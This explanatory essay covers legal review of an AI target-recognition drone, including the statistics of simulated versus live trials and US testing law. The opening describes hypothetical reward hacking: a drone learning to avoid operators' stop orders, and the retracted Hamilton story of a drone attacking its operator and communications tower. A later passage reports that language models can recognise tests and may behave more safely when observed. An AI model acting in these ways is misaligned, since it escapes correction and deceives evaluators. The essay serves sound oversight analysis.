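The example drone learned to recognise vehicles from labelled pictures, so this problem would mainly affect how it flies, if the developer trained that by trial and error. Suppose the drone scores points for each tank it hits and nothing when the operator calls off an attack. If the simulated radio link always fails behind hills, the drone may learn to approach from behind hills, where no order can reach it. A table of hits and misses would not show this habit, so the reviewer would have to ask how often orders to stop got through.

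In a thought experiment by Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, a drone earns points for destroying missile sites, but a human operator can forbid each attack. The drone kills the operator so that nobody can stop it earning points. When its designers penalise killing the operator, it instead destroys the communications tower that carries the operator's orders.

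At a London conference in May 2023, Hamilton described a drone attacking its operator as if this had happened in a simulation, and the story spread widely. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* dates the organisers' correction to 2 June. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator* reports that Hamilton admitted he "mis-spoke" and said the Air Force had never run the experiment. The Air Force also denied conducting any such simulation. The story is therefore no evidence of how any real system behaves, but it gives designers a reason to check what score a drone receives when the operator says no.

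Weapons that use language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, are also harder to review because these models can often tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) cites an earlier study of nine leading models and 1,000 transcripts. Given one transcript from a test and one from real use, the best model would rate the test as more test-like about 83 per cent of the time, and 95 per cent when the transcripts showed a model carrying out tasks with software tools. People did better than the best model overall, according to *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), which warns that a model may seem safer partly because it recognises a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found an internal difference between test prompts and real ones in all six models it examined. A model that recognises a test need not act on it, and *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study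 of 37 open models, treats recognising and acting as separate questions. A reviewer of such a weapon should ask whether the simulated messages and maps look like real ones, and whether the system behaves differently when they look real.

### Surrender, wounds and civilians

Simulators rarely include some of the people whom the law protects most strongly. Additional Protocol I forbids attacks on anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender or is unable to fight because of wounds, as long as they do nothing hostile and don't try to escape. The rule covers people who "in the circumstances, should be recognized" as protected, so failing to notice that someone is protected doesn't always excuse an attack.

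Surrender is hard to simulate because people signal it in different ways. A tank crew might wave a shirt, climb out with their hands up, or turn the gun to the rear and stop. There are few recordings to learn from, and designers who invent the scenes will probably choose a white flag. Engineers can check a rendered flag against a photograph, but they have no comparable way to check that simulated crews surrender as frightened people do.

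The scoring matters as much as the pictures. Suppose that in 50 of the drone's 100,000 simulated attacks, the tank crew was surrendering. If the engineers scored those attacks as hits on tanks, they would still report 20 wrong engagements. The correct total would be 70, or about one in 1,400. In a better test, the engineers would stage several hundred surrenders and report separately how many the drone attacked.

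If engineers teach the drone to spare anyone with a white flag, an enemy crew can wave one and drive on. But some crews who wave a flag will mean it, and they keep their protection even if another crew has faked surrender. Developers therefore can't solve the problem by making the drone ignore flags, though they may be tempted to.

Artillery crews firing at a distant column can't see a white flag, and nobody considers artillery unlawful for that reason. This is a fair argument against requiring every weapon to recognise surrender. It is a weaker defence of a drone that fails to recognise a flag its camera is close enough to show, particularly if an operator is watching the picture and has time to call off the attack.

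Wounded soldiers create a different problem. A tank that has been hit may still look like a tank, and its engine may stay warm for hours. A simulator might remove it, but on a battlefield it stays, with injured people inside and medics around it. The developer would need to test whether a second drone attacks the same tank. A realistic trial could use actors, a damaged vehicle and the drone's camera, with no warhead.

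Civilians in simulators tend to follow scripted rules. They might walk on pavements, drive on roads and run away from explosions. In a war, people also run towards explosions to find relatives, drive fast without lights, follow military convoys because the road ahead seems safe, and take fuel from abandoned vehicles. Any of these could put them beside a target or make them look like one. Interviews with people who have lived through a war would help designers create more realistic scenes, but would not give a reliable figure for how often each behaviour occurs.

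These errors are also hard for soldiers to catch. Arthur Holland Michel, who wrote the UN disarmament institute's report *Known Unknowns*, told Popular Science that soldiers who act on a system's faulty assessment would not necessarily know it was faulty and might have no time to check. Unless tests had shown that the drone ignores medics around a damaged tank, its operators would have no particular reason to look out for them.

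### Whether countermeasures belong to the expected use

A reviewer judges a weapon by its expected use, and a government might say that enemy tricks fall outside it. The argument for including them runs as follows:

1. Expected use covers the setting in which a military means to use a weapon, as well as the way its own soldiers will operate it.
2. The setting for the example drone is a war against an enemy that wants to keep its tanks.
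3. Such an enemy will predictably try disguises, decoys and jamming. Additional Protocol I itself names camouflage and decoys as examples of lawful ruses.
4. Foreseeable countermeasures are therefore part of the drone's expected use.
5. Some of them can cause the drone to attack civilians, or prevent a human from stopping it.
6. The reviewer must therefore examine the foreseeable countermeasures that could have these effects.

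The government might challenge premise 4 by citing the rule that a state need not foresee every misuse of a weapon. But that rule concerns people who use a weapon in ways its owner did not intend. When the enemy jams the drone's radio, the owner is still using the drone as planned. Buchan also quotes the international lawyer Marco Sassòli, who says a reviewer may prohibit a weapon or attach instructions because of its "foreseeable effects" as well as its expected use.

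An enemy who makes a school bus look like a troop carrier may well be guilty of a crime, but the Protocol provides that one side's violations do not release the other from its duties towards civilians, including the duty to take precautions. A state that knows its drone is easy to fool in this way therefore can't just blame the enemy or trust it not to use such disguises.

A more practical objection is that no reviewer can foresee every trick. Years of public play did not expose the ring attack on KataGo, and few people would have thought to include somersaulting Marines in a test plan. If reviewers had to rule out every such surprise, no AI-enabled weapon could pass, including ones that would harm fewer civilians than the artillery they replaced.

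Reviewers need to consider only foreseeable countermeasures, and they can foresee a type of trick without predicting its exact form. For example, they can expect an enemy to look for a pattern that fools a drone without knowing which pattern will work. They can ask for tests of the familiar methods and a serious search for new ones, then reconsider the approval if an enemy finds a method that the search missed. Reviewers will still disagree about how long a search should last, and a rich state can afford a longer one than a poor state.

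When the search leaves serious doubt, Buchan suggests limiting an AI system to stable and predictable settings or keeping it under direct human control. It is hard to limit the example drone to predictable settings, because an enemy will try to make its surroundings unpredictable. Direct human control works only if the drone breaks off its attack when jamming cuts the link to its operator.

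## How much confidence simulated tests can give

The example drone's reviewer would have to decide what the test counts prove even if no enemy ever tried to fool the drone. The developer reports 20 wrong engagements in 100,000 simulated attacks and none in 60 live trials. Both counts depend partly on luck, since repeating the tests could give different numbers. Standard statistical methods that allow for luck put a tight limit on the drone's error rate in the simulator but a very loose one on its error rate in the field. Newer methods that combine live and simulated tests can usefully reduce the number of trials needed to estimate an average, such as the hit rate, but they barely reduce the number needed to estimate how often rare errors occur.

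### What 60 clean live trials show

If the drone's real error rate is p, its chance of completing one trial without a wrong engagement is 1 − p. If the trials don't affect one another, its chance of completing all 60 without a wrong engagement is (1 − p)^60.

| Real error rate | Chance of 60 live trials without a wrong engagement (per cent) |
|---|---|
| 1 in 5,000 | 98.8 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 94.2 |
| 1 in 100 | 54.7 |
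| 1 in 20 | 4.6 |

The reviewer should therefore expect a clean record whether a drone attacks the wrong thing once in 5,000 attacks or once in 1,000. Even a drone that does so once in 100 attacks would pass more often than not.

By convention, statisticians set the upper limit at the error rate that would produce a clean record only 5 per cent of the time. For 60 trials, they solve (1 − p)^60 = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60), or about 4.9 per cent, and say "with 95 per cent confidence" that the real rate is below that figure. Someone who always sets limits this way will set one too low at most one time in 20. The 4.9 per cent is the highest rate that 60 clean trials fail to rule out, not an estimate of the drone's error rate.

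If a system makes no errors in n trials, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its error rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Carter and Woolson (2004) derive this formula in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* for small medical trials, where doctors face the same problem. In their example, up to 31 per cent of patients lose some hearing after a first dose of a cancer drug. If seven patients also take a protective drug and none loses any hearing, the researchers can be 90 per cent confident that the rate with the protective drug is below 31 per cent, but they can't conclude much more. Carter and Woolson warn against calling a treatment harmless just because nothing went wrong in a small trial.

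A common shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of trials, which gives 5 per cent for the drone. Drug-safety specialists use this "rule of three" for side effects that never appeared in trials, and according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, they can apply it to subgroups of patients too. Subgroups make the drone's record look much worse. With only three trials for each of 20 combinations of weather and terrain, the exact limit for each combination is 63 per cent. (The shortcut gives a useless 100 per cent, because it works only for larger numbers.)

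The drone's engineers may be right to believe that it attacks the wrong thing less often than one time in 21, since they know how the software works and have watched it fly. But that confidence rests on evidence other than the 60 trials, and the reviewer needs to see that evidence.

### How many live trials would match the simulator

In the simulator the drone made 20 errors in 100,000 attacks, or 0.02 per cent. The short formula applies only when there are no errors, but the same principle works here. If the drone's underlying error rate in the simulator were 0.029 per cent, it would make 20 errors or fewer in only 5 per cent of such tests. The reviewer can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the underlying simulated rate is below about 0.03 per cent. This allows for luck in the simulated runs but not for any fault in the simulator.

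The developer would need about 10,300 live trials without a wrong engagement to show, from live trials alone, that the real rate is below 0.029 per cent. The drone would probably fail this test even if it were as good as it appears in simulation. At a real rate of one wrong engagement in 5,000 trials, it would make about two in 10,300 and have only a 13 per cent chance of making none.

Even a less demanding target requires many test flights. The law sets no acceptable error rate, so suppose again that the state has chosen one in 1,000. The developer would then need about 3,000 trials without an error. A drone with a real error rate of one in 5,000 would have a 55 per cent chance of achieving this. One error would raise the requirement to about 4,700 trials.

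Carmakers have the same difficulty on a larger scale. Liu and Feng (2024) write in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* that evaluating a driverless car's safety takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving. They also point out that the problem gets worse as the car improves, because a safer car produces fewer failures to study.

### Pairing live and simulated runs

The developer could check the simulator against the field by recreating each live trial in simulation, as engineers do in validation. But when errors are rare, even a drone that did the same thing in both every time would provide only weak evidence that the low simulated error rate carries over to the field.

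Take any scene in which the real drone makes a wrong engagement. Either the simulated drone also makes one in that scene, or the two disagree. The real error rate therefore can't exceed the sum of two others:

real rate ≤ simulated rate + rate of disagreement

The simulated rate is below 0.03 per cent. If the developer pairs all 60 live trials with simulated runs and finds no disagreement, the rate of disagreement is still only known to be below 4.9 per cent, because there were only 60 pairs. Adding the two limits gives about 4.9 per cent, the same limit the reviewer started with.

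Strictly, the combined limit is a little worse. Each of the two limits has a 5 per cent chance of being too low, so a reviewer who wants 95 per cent confidence in both together has to use a higher confidence level for each. At 97.5 per cent each, the two limits add up to 6 per cent.

Running the simulator for longer would not help, because the simulated rate is already a tiny part of the total. Only more pairs would help, and every pair includes a live trial. To show a real rate below one in 1,000 this way, the developer would need about 4,200 pairs without a disagreement. Without a simulator, about 3,000 clean live trials would be enough.

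Paired live and simulated tests are much better at exposing a bad simulator. If the live and simulated drones disagreed in one scene in ten, 60 pairs would almost certainly include at least one disagreement.

### Averages, where a good simulator does help

Simulation is more useful for measuring things that happen often, such as hits on a target. Suppose the drone hits its target in 48 of the 60 live trials, or 80 per cent, and in 51 of the simulated copies of those trials, or 85 per cent. Over all 100,000 simulated attacks, it hits 82 per cent of the time.

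The simulated drone did better in the 60 copies than in the simulated attacks as a whole, so the live trials probably used slightly easy scenes and the live hit rate of 80 per cent is slightly too high. The pairs also suggest that the simulator overstates the hit rate by five percentage points. Subtracting this from the simulated rate of 82 per cent gives a corrected hit rate of 77 per cent.

Prediction-powered inference estimates the average live result by taking the average simulated result over many runs and adding the average difference, live minus simulated, across scenes tested both ways. The simulator can be badly biased without biasing the estimate, provided that the scenes tested both ways are a random sample of the scenes that matter.

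How much the simulator helps depends on the correlation, r, between live and simulated results in the same scene. If the results rise and fall together perfectly, r is 1, and if they are unrelated, it is 0. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, give the mathematics for a close relative of the method, which also adjusts how much weight the simulator gets. With n pairs and k extra simulated runs, the variance of the estimate, a measure of how much luck affects it, is:

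(V/n) × (1 − r² × k/(k + n))

Here V is the variance of a single live result. As the developer adds simulated runs, k/(k + n) approaches 1 and the variance of the estimate approaches V(1 − r²)/n. An ordinary average of m live trials has a variance of V/m, so n live trials combined with simulation can give an estimate as precise as one from up to n/(1 − r²) live trials alone. At a correlation of 0.8, the drone's 60 trials would be equivalent to up to 60/0.36, or about 167. With only 600 extra simulated runs, they would be equivalent to about 143. At a correlation of 0.5, they could never be equivalent to more than 80.

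Luo and colleagues tried their method on driverless cars and a four-legged robot. For the cars, they used a simulator that reconstructs recorded drives, and measured how close the car came to other vehicles at junctions. The correlation between simulated and real results was above 0.9, and 138 paired drives gave as precise an average as 807 real drives alone. For the robot, they measured how well it followed the commanded speed and direction. The correlation over 200 pairs was 0.07, so the simulator was almost no help. Training a model on 50 of the pairs to predict the real results from the simulated ones raised the correlation to 0.62. The variance of the estimate still fell by only about 6 per cent, because the team could not reuse those 50 pairs to calculate it.

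The experiment closest to the drone's situation also used 60 pairs. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) tested a robot arm that picks up toy kitchen items. They made a 3D model of each item from a photograph, matched the simulated cameras and table to the real ones, and scored each attempt from 0 (no grasp) to 1 (complete success). Their method, SureSim, applies prediction-powered inference to the scores.

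For one control program, the correlation between simulated and real results was 0.72. Adding 700 simulated trials narrowed the range of uncertainty about the average score from 0.187 to 0.16, which reduced the number of real trials needed by about a quarter. For a second program, with a correlation of 0.59, the reduction was about a fifth. Both reductions are well below the theoretical maximum. At a correlation of 0.72, the formula implies that 60 real trials supplemented by simulation could give as much precision as up to 125 real trials alone. Much of the shortfall probably comes from using intervals that remain valid for small samples.

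Badithela and colleagues then left out the hardest of the four positions where they had placed the items. The second program now did well nearly everywhere, and the simulator could not predict its few remaining variations, so the correlation fell to about −0.05 and simulation no longer saved any trials. In the harder test, they also increased the number of simulated runs to 50,000, but the uncertainty stopped shrinking at a level set by the 60 pairs.

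A reviewer should check what a quoted correlation refers to. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 between real success rates and those predicted by a learned simulator. That figure is based on the averages of six robot control programs over 90 sessions each. The correlation shows that the simulator ranks programs well, but not that it predicts individual trials. Anyone who put 0.983 into the formula would wrongly conclude that 60 live trials were as informative as about 1,800.

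### Why these methods don't rescue the drone's error rate

For 60 pairs to give as much information as 3,000 live trials, the correlation would have to be about 0.99. If the live and simulated drones made rare errors equally often, this correlation would mean they made about 99 per cent of those errors in the same scenes. The developer could not show this with 60 error-free pairs.

Prediction-powered inference can even make the record look better than it is. With no wrong engagements in any of the 60 pairs, the correction is zero and the estimated real error rate is 0.02 per cent. A formula meant for large samples would attach almost no uncertainty to that correction, because all the differences were the same. Badithela and colleagues avoided such formulas for a similar reason. In their simulated checks, intervals from one formula appeared to miss the true average more often as they added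 simulated data.

Researchers have since extended these methods. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) applies prediction-powered inference to delicate robot tasks, using simulated scenes reconstructed from photographs. *X4Val* (2026) uses a trained model to draw on data from other settings, including data without matching pairs. It estimates only averages and leaves rare extreme outcomes to future work.

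A newer approach treats testing as a series of bets. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (Mahboob, Chen and Weng, 2026) uses it to estimate real performance, and *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) extends it to set limits on that performance. Suppose someone claims that the drone's error rate is exactly 10 per cent. A gambler who doubts this starts with £1 and bets on each live trial before it takes place, at odds that would be fair if the claim were true. If the claim is true, the gambler has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching £20, so reaching £20 is good evidence against it. Engineers repeat the exercise for every possible error rate and keep the rates for which the gambler never reaches £20.

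The gambler uses the simulators only to choose bets. Good simulators lead to good bets, which eliminate wrong rates sooner. If the simulators are bad, the gambler loses money and more rates survive, but the result is still valid. Engineers can also check the results after every trial and stop whenever they like, which would invalidate many ordinary limits. In tests on artificial data and real robots, Chen and Weng's intervals were on average about half as wide as those from competing methods, and about a third narrower with 30 or fewer real trials.

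For the drone, however, even the best possible bets give the same upper limit on the error rate, 4.9 per cent. The strongest bet against an error rate p is to stake everything on each trial being clean, which multiplies the gambler's money by 1/(1 − p) each time. After 60 clean trials, £1 has become 1/(1 − p)^60 pounds, which reaches £20 when p is 4.9 per cent. No method could do better without assuming something about how the simulator relates to the field. A drone with a real error rate of 4 per cent would complete 60 clean trials about 9 per cent of the time, so a method that ruled out 4 per cent on that evidence would be wrong too often to meet the 5 per cent rule.

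Some methods, such as one that Chen and Weng describe, start from an assumption about how large the sim-to-real gap could be. If the drone's engineers assumed that its rate in the field is at most 0.05 percentage points higher than in simulation, they could put its real rate below 0.08 per cent. The reviewer would then have to ask what basis they had for that assumption.

### Searching simulations for failures

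In ordinary simulated tests, nothing goes wrong in most runs. Engineers can instead search for failures directly. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) distinguishes three aims for such a search: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating how often failures happen, which is the only one of the three that produces an error rate.

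Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure. A program controls the disturbances in the simulator, such as gusts of wind or sensor noise, and learns by trial and error. It scores points for making the system fail and loses points for using unlikely disturbances. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) demonstrates the method on a prototype system that warns aircraft of collisions, and finds likely ways for two planes to come dangerously close. Engineers still use it, most recently on ships' systems in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026). A variant looks for situations in which one system fails and another does not. After a software update, the drone's developer could use it to compare the old version with the new one.

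Koren and Corso (2020) observe in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* that the probability of the most likely failure is an upper limit on the probability of any other. This limit applies to each failure separately, so the total probability of failure can be much higher. If the drone's most likely failure occurs once in a million attacks and 1,000 others are just as likely, the drone will fail about once in 1,000 attacks. The limit also depends on the search having found the most likely failure and not merely a likely one. Searches of this kind tend to settle on one failure and leave the others unexplored, according to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024).

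To get an error rate from a search, engineers use importance sampling, in which they make dangerous scenes more common and then correct for the change. Suppose that a bus at dusk appears in one in 1,000 of the drone's simulated attacks. The engineers add a bus at dusk to 500 of 1,000 new runs, and the drone attacks the bus in 50 of them. Because they made these scenes 500 times more common, they count each error as 1/500 of an error. The 50 errors then count as 0.1 errors in 1,000 attacks, a rate of one in 10,000. In 1,000 ordinary runs, the drone would have met about one bus at dusk, too few to estimate the error rate.

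In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues used this idea to test driverless cars. They trained the surrounding simulated cars to drive normally most of the time but make a dangerous move at chosen moments, such as when it was most likely to reveal a weakness. To make this training possible, they discarded the stretches of driving in which no move would have affected safety. On a simulated two-lane motorway, ordinary testing needed about 190 million runs to measure the crash rate to within 30 per cent. Their method needed about 91,000 on average, roughly 2,100 times fewer. In a larger comparison, crashes were about 20,000 times more common with the trained traffic, but after weighting, the crash rates agreed with those from ordinary simulated driving.

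Feng and colleagues call their results "unbiased", meaning that on average they match the results of ordinary simulated traffic. The method reaches the simulator's answer much faster but doesn't make that answer more accurate. They had good reason to trust their simulated traffic because they modelled it on large collections of recorded driving, but nobody has comparable recordings of civilian traffic around tanks in a future war. If buses at dusk turned up in one real attack in 50 instead of the assumed one in 1,000, errors involving them would be 20 times as common as the calculation suggested.

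The developer already has a fairly precise estimate of the example drone's simulated error rate, so it has little need for a faster way to measure it. A search would be more useful for finding faults to fix and conditions to avoid. It could also show which scenes are worth staging in live trials with a real drone. But the developer would have to report those trials separately or weight them, and weighting reduces the effective sample size. In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026), 50 weighted runs on a real robot had an effective sample size of only about 12.

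### When the assumptions fail

All these calculations assume that the trials are independent, meaning that knowing the result of one does not help predict the next. Live trials are often not independent. If the developer flew the drone's 60 trials on six days, ten a day, with the same tanks in the same field, the ten trials on any one day may have been nearly identical. In the extreme case, the developer has only six independent results, and the limit on the error rate rises from 4.9 to 39 per cent.

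Simulated runs can be near copies of one another. Suppose the simulator builds all 100,000 attacks from 200 landscapes, and one real landscape in 300 contains something that causes the drone to make a mistake. There is about an even chance that none of the 200 contains it, in which case more runs on the same landscapes would never reveal the problem. A reviewer should therefore ask how many different landscapes, vehicles and weather records were used in the runs.

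The calculations also assume that the test scenes represent the conditions in which the military will use the weapon. If all 60 live trials took place in daylight and 30 per cent of real attacks took place at night, the drone could attack the wrong thing in every night attack and still pass every trial. Pairing doesn't remove this assumption. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that real test data often over-represents interesting or dangerous situations, and *X4Val* requires the samples in its final estimate to come from the conditions of actual use. Even in SureSim's tests, about 120 toy kitchen items had to represent everything the robot might pick up.

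A clean record is also weaker evidence if earlier versions failed. A drone that attacks the wrong thing once in 20 attacks has a 4.6 per cent chance of completing 60 trials without an error. If the developer tested up to 20 such versions and submitted the first one to pass, the chance that at least one would pass is about 61 per cent. The limit of 4.9 per cent holds only if the developer chose the version and the number of trials before testing.

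## What United States law and policy accept as evidence

The main American rules on autonomous weapons regulate who must approve a weapon and what kind of testing counts. They don't set a permitted rate of wrong engagements or a required level of statistical confidence. A weapon like the example drone would go through a legal review, approval by senior officials, developmental testing and operational testing, although these stages overlap. Congress has prohibited relying on simulation alone by law, but only for the operational testing of major programmes. Most of the other rules are Pentagon policy, which officials can change without Congress.

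### Legal review and senior approval

In the United States, the requirement for legal review comes from policy. The central policy for weapons that choose their own targets is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive requires an armed service or defence agency that intends to buy or modify such a weapon to arrange a legal review. Lawyers complete a preliminary review before formal development begins and a further review before fielding, both in coordination with the department's general counsel. The reviews must address all applicable domestic and international law, particularly the law of war. The directive refers to other department documents for the procedure and doesn't specify what test evidence the lawyers need.

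An autonomous weapon also needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The directive defines it as a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding. Some defensive weapons are exempt, such as a supervised gun that defends a crewed ship against incoming missiles. The example drone attacks rather than defends, so it would need approval even if an operator could call off each attack.

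Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, are also exempt from senior approval. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a type of tank does not, so a drone that searches an area for any armoured vehicle is autonomous. The same drone might count as semi-autonomous if the military intended to launch it only at formations an operator had already selected, though its software would still have to distinguish those tanks from a passing tractor.

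Before development, the officials must verify that there are plans for testing "to a sufficient standard consistent with the potential consequences of an unintended engagement". This resembles the argument that a reviewer needs more evidence for a more dangerous use, and is just as imprecise. Before fielding, they must verify that the testing assessed performance under realistic conditions and that the legal review is complete. The weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, targets, setting or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the old approval no longer covers them.

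The deputy secretary of defense can waive senior approval in cases of urgent military need, but the directive's separate requirements for testing and legal review still apply. Human Rights Watch (2023) and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic urged the Pentagon to limit waivers and make its reviews transparent. They noted that the directive does not apply to the CIA, which has played an active role in the use of armed drones.

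### The directive's standard for testing

The directive requires the Department of Defense to have "sufficient confidence" that an autonomous weapon will work as expected under realistic conditions, against "adaptive adversaries" who use whatever countermeasures they could plausibly manage. A test against an enemy that never changes its tactics would therefore not be enough. The directive also lists jamming, spoofing and decoys among the possible causes of failure.

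The 2012 version of the Department of Defense's directive was stricter in one respect, because it required measures to "ensure" that weapons functioned as anticipated. The defence analyst Paul Scharre (2023) calls the new phrase "a softer requirement". It is also more realistic, since no number of tests can ensure that an error never happens. But "sufficient" lets officials decide how much confidence is enough. The example drone's 60 error-free live trials support 95 per cent confidence that its error rate is below 4.9 per cent, and an official could accept or reject that figure without breaching the directive.

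The directive does not define an acceptable error rate either. The Pentagon has to reduce unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". An unintended engagement is an attack on people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target. The term also covers unacceptable collateral damage. An intended attack can still be unlawful, as it would be if a commander deliberately sent the drone after an armoured ambulance.

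These testing requirements apply however the Pentagon buys the weapon. When engineers change the software after initial operational testing, they must use automated tools such as simulation "whenever feasible" to check that critical safety features still work. Testers must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the software with new data, which would matter if an enemy put tyres on its tanks and the drone stopped recognising them.

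Much of the evidence about a new weapon comes from developmental testing, in which engineers look for faults while they can still change the design. The Pentagon's advice on this stage includes the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (Department of Defense, 2025). The Pentagon's two test offices also produced the *Modeling and Simulation for T&E Guidebook* (Department of Defense, 2025), which explains how to develop, validate and accredit simulators. Another guidebook, on testing autonomous systems, lists Directive 3000.09 among the policies that testers must follow, so the directive was still in force when the guidebook came out in September 2025 (Department of Defense, 2025).

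### The law against testing only in simulation

In operational testing, troops use a finished weapon in conditions as close to combat as the testers can arrange. Under section 4171 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, a major weapon programme cannot go beyond low-rate initial production, meaning the first limited batches, until initial operational testing is complete. For this purpose, an assessment "based exclusively on" computer modelling, simulation or the study of programme documents does not count as operational testing. Congress passed the rule in 1989 as section 2399 and later renumbered it. It remains in the U.S. Code as of a release that postdates the defence act for fiscal year 2026.

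The ban is narrow because it covers only assessments that rest "exclusively" on simulation, so adding one real flight to 100,000 simulated ones would avoid it. The main safeguard against this is DOT&E, which must give written approval to the operational test plan for a major programme. After the testing, it reports to the defence secretary and Congress on whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. The Pentagon cannot decide on full production until Congress has the report. DOT&E can still accept a great deal of simulation, as it did for the final 42 per cent of the F-35's mission trials.

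Section 4171 controls production and does not forbid the use of an untested weapon in combat. If the Pentagon puts a weapon into operational use before deciding on full production, the section requires DOT&E to report as soon as practicable. A lawyer therefore can't assume that a weapon in service has passed its operational tests.

The ban on simulation-only testing covers major defence acquisition programmes that involve major weapon systems, along with their designated major subprogrammes and parts of the missile defence system. It does not cover smaller programmes or those on the middle-tier route, which the Pentagon uses for rapid prototyping and fielding. Because a programme's size depends mainly on its cost, a cheap weapon can fall outside the ban however dangerous its software is.

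Congress and its advisers have worried about simulation for decades. The National Academies' *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1998) cited the law in arguing that simulation could not replace operational testing. Twenty years later, the negotiators of the 2019 defence act were concerned that programmes were replacing real-world tests with models that nobody had verified, validated or accredited, according to an extract on Wifcon, a government contracting site. Section 139 of title 10 of the U.S. Code now gives the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) a right to prompt access to simulation data, including validation and accreditation records.

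### The manuals on AI and simulation

DOT&E issued detailed manuals on both subjects on 9 December 2024, and the Pentagon's directives website still carried them in April 2025. The AI manual, Department of Defense Manual 5000.101 (2024), concentrates on systems that learn from labelled examples and excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature. It covers the example drone's target recognition, but not its flight software if the developer trained that by trial and error.

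Developers may train a system on real data, synthetic data or both, but testers may not use the training data to evaluate operational performance. The drone's 4,000 real training images would therefore not qualify as test data. Testers need an independent dataset that shares no examples with the developer's data, and they must keep it from the developer. The dataset must represent operational conditions and include some examples unlike those used in training.

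The independent dataset may itself be synthetic, so it can repeat errors in the training data. Suppose the testers rendered 10,000 new scenes in the simulator that produced the drone's training images. If none matched a training image, the dataset would meet the rule against shared examples. But if the simulator never puts mud on a tractor, the new scenes would have the same flaw as the training images. A reviewer who wanted real images could cite the requirement that the dataset represent operational conditions. The test plan must also identify which data are real and which are synthetic, and describe how the training data relate to the test data, so the reviewer could check for this problem.

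Under the AI manual, simulation complements live data and is useful for rare or dangerous conditions. Testers must have access to the training data and the trained model. Live fire testing, which examines how weapons damage targets and withstand attack, must include attempts to deceive the AI and to corrupt its data. The developer of the example drone could not meet these requirements with just a table of hits and misses.

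The Department of Defense's companion manual, *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024), applies when testers use simulated results in place of live data they would otherwise need. An official in the operational test agency or live fire organisation accredits each simulator for a particular use and range of conditions. Engineers cannot validate a simulator with data they used to build, fit or train it.

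If no live data exist for some conditions, such as an encounter with an enemy's newest tank, engineers can vary the simulator's inputs, compare the simulator with a more detailed model or ask experts to examine it. They must explain the limitations, and the lack of live data may still prevent accreditation for those conditions. The manual also requires engineers to estimate the simulator's random error and any constant error, which would remain however many times they ran it.

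### How test results reach the lawyers

The rules specify who tests a weapon much more clearly than how the results reach the legal reviewer. Under the Department of Defense's general instruction on operational testing, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), test organisations send their reports to the head of the armed service, the programme manager and, for programmes on DOT&E's oversight list, DOT&E. The department's simulation manual directs validation and accreditation reports to the programme manager, the test team and, for programmes on the same list, DOT&E. Neither document includes the lawyers who review the weapon among the recipients.

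Under Directive 3000.09, the working group that supports senior approval includes representatives of the Department of Defense's general counsel, DOT&E and the office that oversees developmental testing. When a weapon needs senior approval, a lawyer could ask this group for the test record. The officials who approve fielding also have to verify both the testing and the legal review. But the directive doesn't require the lawyers reviewing a weapon to read the test reports, or to wait for the final tests before completing their review. A semi-autonomous weapon may not need senior approval, and its lawyers would then have to get the test results some other way.

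Even a complete test report may not answer the legal questions. DOT&E's main task is to decide whether a weapon is effective and suitable for combat, and a drone could be both while attacking too many civilian vehicles. Lawyers can still use some of the evidence. Under the AI manual, testers measure how often a system does something it wasn't meant to do, and live fire tests cover collateral damage where appropriate. The reviewer of the example drone should ask early for separate figures on tractors, buses and surrendering crews, because testers may be unable to supply them later if they haven't planned to record them.

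### A smaller test office and fewer public reports

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a large cut to DOT&E. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) justifies the cut by citing an internal review that identified "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that affected the Pentagon's ability to deploy the best systems quickly. Hegseth expected to save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon's Independent Test Office* (2025). Military Times (2025) reported that the order cut the office from 94 staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader.

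The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that reorganising the testing office had streamlined some processes but reduced its capacity for oversight. The remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. The streamlining supports part of Hegseth's case, but the reduced oversight suggests that he cut more than redundant work.

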